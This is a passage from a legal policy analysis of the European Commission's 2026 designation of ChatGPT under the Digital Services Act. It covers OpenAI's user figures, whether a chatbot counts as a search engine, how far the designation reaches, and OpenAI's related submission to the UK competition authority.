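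That would simplify enforcement, but it would not settle how broadly the presumption in recital 118 applies. The presumption covers a model only "to the extent that" it is part of the designated service, so how much it helps OpenAI depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

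## From reported user numbers to designation: is ChatGPT a search engine?

The Commission did not include ChatGPT when it designated the first very large services under the DSA in April 2023. An official said that future AI legislation was more likely to cover it, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, and then had to report how many people in the EU used it.

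The early figures were below the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI reported 11.2 million monthly users at the end of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The average then rose to 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. The latest figure, from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

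For comparison, PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Google Search has 364 million monthly users in the EU and Microsoft's Bing has 119 million. Companies supply these numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI said in October 2025 that its user figure covered people who used the search function and "not ChatGPT use as a whole", as Euronews (2025) reported. OpenAI's DSA page gives no figure for the whole product. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, also bases its chatbot's figure on queries "with web search", according to DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*.

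The choice of which users to count mattered most in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI was 3.7 million users short of the threshold. If it had counted everybody who used ChatGPT, it would probably have crossed the threshold months earlier. Since October 2025 it has been far above the threshold on either count. The choice still matters because it indicates which part of ChatGPT OpenAI considers to be the regulated service.

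Lorente and Gardhouse would count all of ChatGPT's users, because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. They cite an estimate that 46% of prompts lead to a web search. If that is roughly right, most regular users trigger at least one search a month, which should be enough to count them as search users. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine of AWO, a Brussels consultancy, instead call search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Searches may involve a large share of users but a much smaller share of replies, so OpenAI's figure is a poor guide to how many of ChatGPT's replies involve a search.

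OpenAI reports more broadly on how it moderates content. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, as well as ChatGPT Search. OpenAI may have included the chat interface because it stores users' prompts and files, or out of caution, so the report is not an admission that the DSA regulates every reply. But having included the chat interface, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the DSA does not apply to it at all.

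### The argument that a chatbot is not a search engine

ChatGPT composes its own answers, often without looking anything up, whereas a search engine finds pages that other people wrote. The DSA applies only to intermediaries, and a company is not an intermediary for text it produces itself.

Neither OpenAI nor the trade bodies appear to have made this argument in public. OpenAI has published user numbers for ChatGPT search under the DSA since 2024, which makes little sense unless it accepts that the search function is a search engine. The clearest version of the argument comes from Hacker and colleagues, academics who argued in 2023, as Lorente and Gardhouse recount, that large generative models cannot be hosting services because the model produces the text and the user does not. They relied on a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose its neutral position by promoting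 its users' content, and a company whose model writes the content goes further than that.

In October 2025, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* called designation "hypothetical" because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. A few weeks later, PYMNTS's *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025) described the Commission as struggling to decide how to classify it.

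The argument works for replies that ChatGPT writes without searching, but it is much weaker for replies that draw on a search. The DSA's definition allows results "in any format", and Google now puts AI-written summaries above its links. If composing an answer took a service outside the definition, Google could escape its duties by removing the links.

The EU's legislators also considered this situation in recital 119 of the AI Act. They described a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, "incorporates the results into its existing knowledge" and generates "a single output" from several sources, which is a good description of ChatGPT's search function. They thought such a chatbot could be an online search engine even though it mixes its own knowledge with what it finds. But the recital dates from two years after the DSA, so it is better evidence of how legislators later understood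 the definition than of what they meant when they wrote it.

The point about hosting is stronger, but mainly as an argument about liability, which the DSA treats separately from a service's duties. The 2011 ruling concerned whether eBay could rely on its protection from liability for what its sellers posted. Hacker and colleagues give a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT writes, but that doesn't justify exempting its search function.

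### How far the functional reading goes

Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argued for designation six months before it happened, in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). They would classify a service by what it does for its users. ChatGPT scans relevant websites and gives the user a shortcut to their contents, which serves the same purpose as a list of links. They point out that the Commission took a similar "functional approach" to the word "provider" in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. That decision shows how the Commission reads the DSA, but a court might disagree. When Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi wrote, no court had interpreted the search engine definition for generative AI.

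Their other arguments are about harm. For example, publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years as people read AI summaries instead. This may be a good reason to regulate ChatGPT, but designation depends on whether ChatGPT meets the definition of a search engine and how many users it has.

They also acknowledge the cost, citing estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million, by CCIA's research centre, to €260 million a year, by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Costs this high give any company a reason to keep the regulated part of its product small.

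Lorente and Gardhouse extend the functional reading to ChatGPT even when it does not search. A model learns from much of the internet during training and can answer many of the same questions as a search engine. They cite research suggesting that models retrieve some facts from their parameters in a fairly simple way, and they compare this to looking something up in an index.

This reading is too broad. The definition requires a service to let people search websites, and a model that answers from its training data does not search any. Under this reading, a chatbot running on a laptop with no internet connection could meet that part of the definition. Recital 119 does not support the reading either, since it covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" it performs searches.

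### The designation of August 2026

By early 2026, the Commission was leaning towards classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. One of its officials told Agence Europe that ChatGPT "is like a search engine" because it can send people to websites (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). The official said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. In April, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's user numbers, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

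The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) notes that this was the first time the EU had put a chatbot under these rules. The Commission gave its reasons in two sentences of a press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*: ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

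That explains why ChatGPT's search function is covered, but leaves open whether the rest of ChatGPT is. The press release names ChatGPT as the designated service, without limiting it to search, although the user figure behind the decision was for search alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless describe the new duties as applying to the search function. OpenAI does not appear to have contested the designation, and its DSA page still refers to "ChatGPT search (i.e. our online search features)".

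The European Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land reported an earlier deadline of the end of December, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November. On the Commission's timetable, OpenAI did not yet have to meet the extra duties in early December 2026.

There was also no sign by then of a court challenge, a published text of the decision or a formal request to OpenAI for information. The reach of the designation may not be clear for years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and two years later fined it for a poor risk assessment.

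Advertising could sooner test which parts of ChatGPT count as a search engine. In August 2026, OpenAI began showing European users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans ads chosen partly by the topic of the conversation. The DSA will require OpenAI to list the ads shown on its search engine in a public repository. If a conversation without a web search is not part of the search engine, OpenAI could argue that it need not list ads shown in that conversation.

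### Three prompts under two readings

A narrow reading of the designation limits OpenAI's extra duties to replies that draw on a web search, while a broad reading extends them to the whole conversation. The broad reading does not require every reply to be a search result, because the DSA makes providers assess risks from a service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The Commission also used the phrase "any related system" when it described its new powers to investigate.

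Past designations favour the narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. In January 2026, it designated WhatsApp because 51.7 million people used Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature. But private messages and public posts are in separate parts of those apps, whereas ChatGPT can reply with and without a search in the same conversation.

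Suppose a voter in Lyon asks ChatGPT who is standing in her local election. ChatGPT would normally search the web, so both readings would cover its answer, and OpenAI would have to consider whether such answers leave out candidates or rely on poor sources. If ChatGPT answered from its training data, the narrow reading would not cover the answer, even though that answer would be more likely to be out of date. OpenAI could close this gap by making ChatGPT search whenever somebody asks about an election.

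She then asks whom she should vote for. ChatGPT looks up the parties' programmes, then discusses housing and tax with her for ten more replies without searching again. The narrow reading covers the first reply but probably not the other ten, even if ChatGPT invents a scandal about a candidate in the last one. A regulator could use recital 119 to argue that the later replies still draw on the search results, but that argument weakens as the conversation moves away from the programmes. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, also concludes that a conversation about whom to vote for may not be covered.

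Now suppose she tells ChatGPT that she has felt hopeless since losing her job. It replies without searching, so only the broad reading covers the conversation. If ChatGPT eventually looks up a helpline for her, the narrow reading covers that reply but not the hour of conversation before it, and it is hard to see why a safety law should treat the two differently.

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, made a similar complaint after the designation. She called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and said the law's strongest duties did not cover the risks of the chatbot itself. Her examples, as The Next Web reported, were emotional dependence on chatbots and manipulative or addictive designs. She wanted the Commission to explain which of its current rules apply.

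Her criticism holds if the narrow reading is correct, but the Commission could answer much of it by adopting the broad reading. It has already used the DSA against addictive design, issuing preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 over the design of Instagram and Facebook. Leufer, the digital rights analyst, wants the Commission to examine ChatGPT's design in the same way.

Even the narrow reading would let the Commission examine some of Schaldemose's concerns. The language model that writes ChatGPT's search answers is plainly part of the search service, so OpenAI would have to assess whether that model invents facts or flatters users when it answers a search. It is less clear whether OpenAI must also assess what happens when people use the same model for companionship. The words "related systems" are broad enough to allow this, but they don't clearly require it.

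### Would a platform label have helped OpenAI?

The alternative was to call ChatGPT a very large online platform. The Next Web argues that this would have shielded OpenAI from liability, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post.

That overstates the effect of the label, because designation does not change who supplied the content, and ChatGPT's model writes its replies. But the label could have helped OpenAI indirectly. To call the chat function a platform, the Commission would have had to argue that users supply the information in conversations and OpenAI spreads it to the public. If ChatGPT then falsely accused somebody of a crime, OpenAI could have quoted the Commission's reasoning in court to argue that a user had supplied the accusation. A judge could have disagreed, but the argument would have carried more weight than it does now.

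The platform label would also have fit private conversations poorly, though it suits custom GPTs better. Lorente and Gardhouse would treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, and have OpenAI assess the risks of both. The number of custom GPT users is not public, so it is unclear whether custom GPTs alone would reach 45 million. Even for custom GPTs, the exemption might protect OpenAI for instructions that a user wrote, but it would be much harder to apply to the replies.

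João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks ChatGPT also has a third function, in which it resembles a publisher of its own content. Neither label fits that function well.

### What OpenAI told the UK competition authority

In Britain, OpenAI has asked a regulator to treat ChatGPT as a rival to search engines. In January 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring Google to show people a list of search services to choose from on Android phones and in Chrome. In its response on 6 March, OpenAI (2026) asked for the list to include chatbots with a search function.

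OpenAI told the CMA that services such as ChatGPT were "functionally very similar" to AI Overviews and AI Mode, two Google features in which a model works search results into its answer. The CMA already treats both as part of general search. OpenAI objected to a proposed requirement that a service must market general search as "a core and central part" of what it offers. It wanted the CMA to accept chatbots that retrieve information from the web and that people can use instead of Google, but not specialised chatbots.

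OpenAI's submission to the CMA is mostly consistent with what the company does under the DSA. OpenAI based its case on ChatGPT's search function and did not claim that everything ChatGPT writes is a search result. It suggested measuring a service's popularity by how many people use that function or how many searches they make. The submission still makes it harder for OpenAI to argue in Brussels that an answer written by a model cannot be a search result. The two laws have different purposes and definitions, but the description of how ChatGPT works should be the same under both.

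Another passage is harder to reconcile with how OpenAI counts users for the DSA, which separates ChatGPT search from the rest of ChatGPT. The CMA had also proposed letting publishers stop Google from using their content in its AI services. OpenAI argued there was "no principled basis" for distinguishing Google's general AI services, such as the Gemini chatbot, from its AI search features, partly because the two rely on closely related models.

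A publisher may not care which Google product uses its articles, whereas the DSA's definition of a search engine depends on whether a service searches the web. But if related models are a reason to treat Google's chatbot and search features alike, the Commission could use the same reasoning to treat ChatGPT's chat function as a system related to its search engine.

OpenAI could also benefit from ChatGPT being classed as a search engine in the EU. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest tech companies, the Commission decided in July 2026 that Google must share search data with rivals. Chatbots with a search function can qualify for this data if they meet that law's own definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. But the same law puts strict duties on the most powerful search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually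 become one of them.
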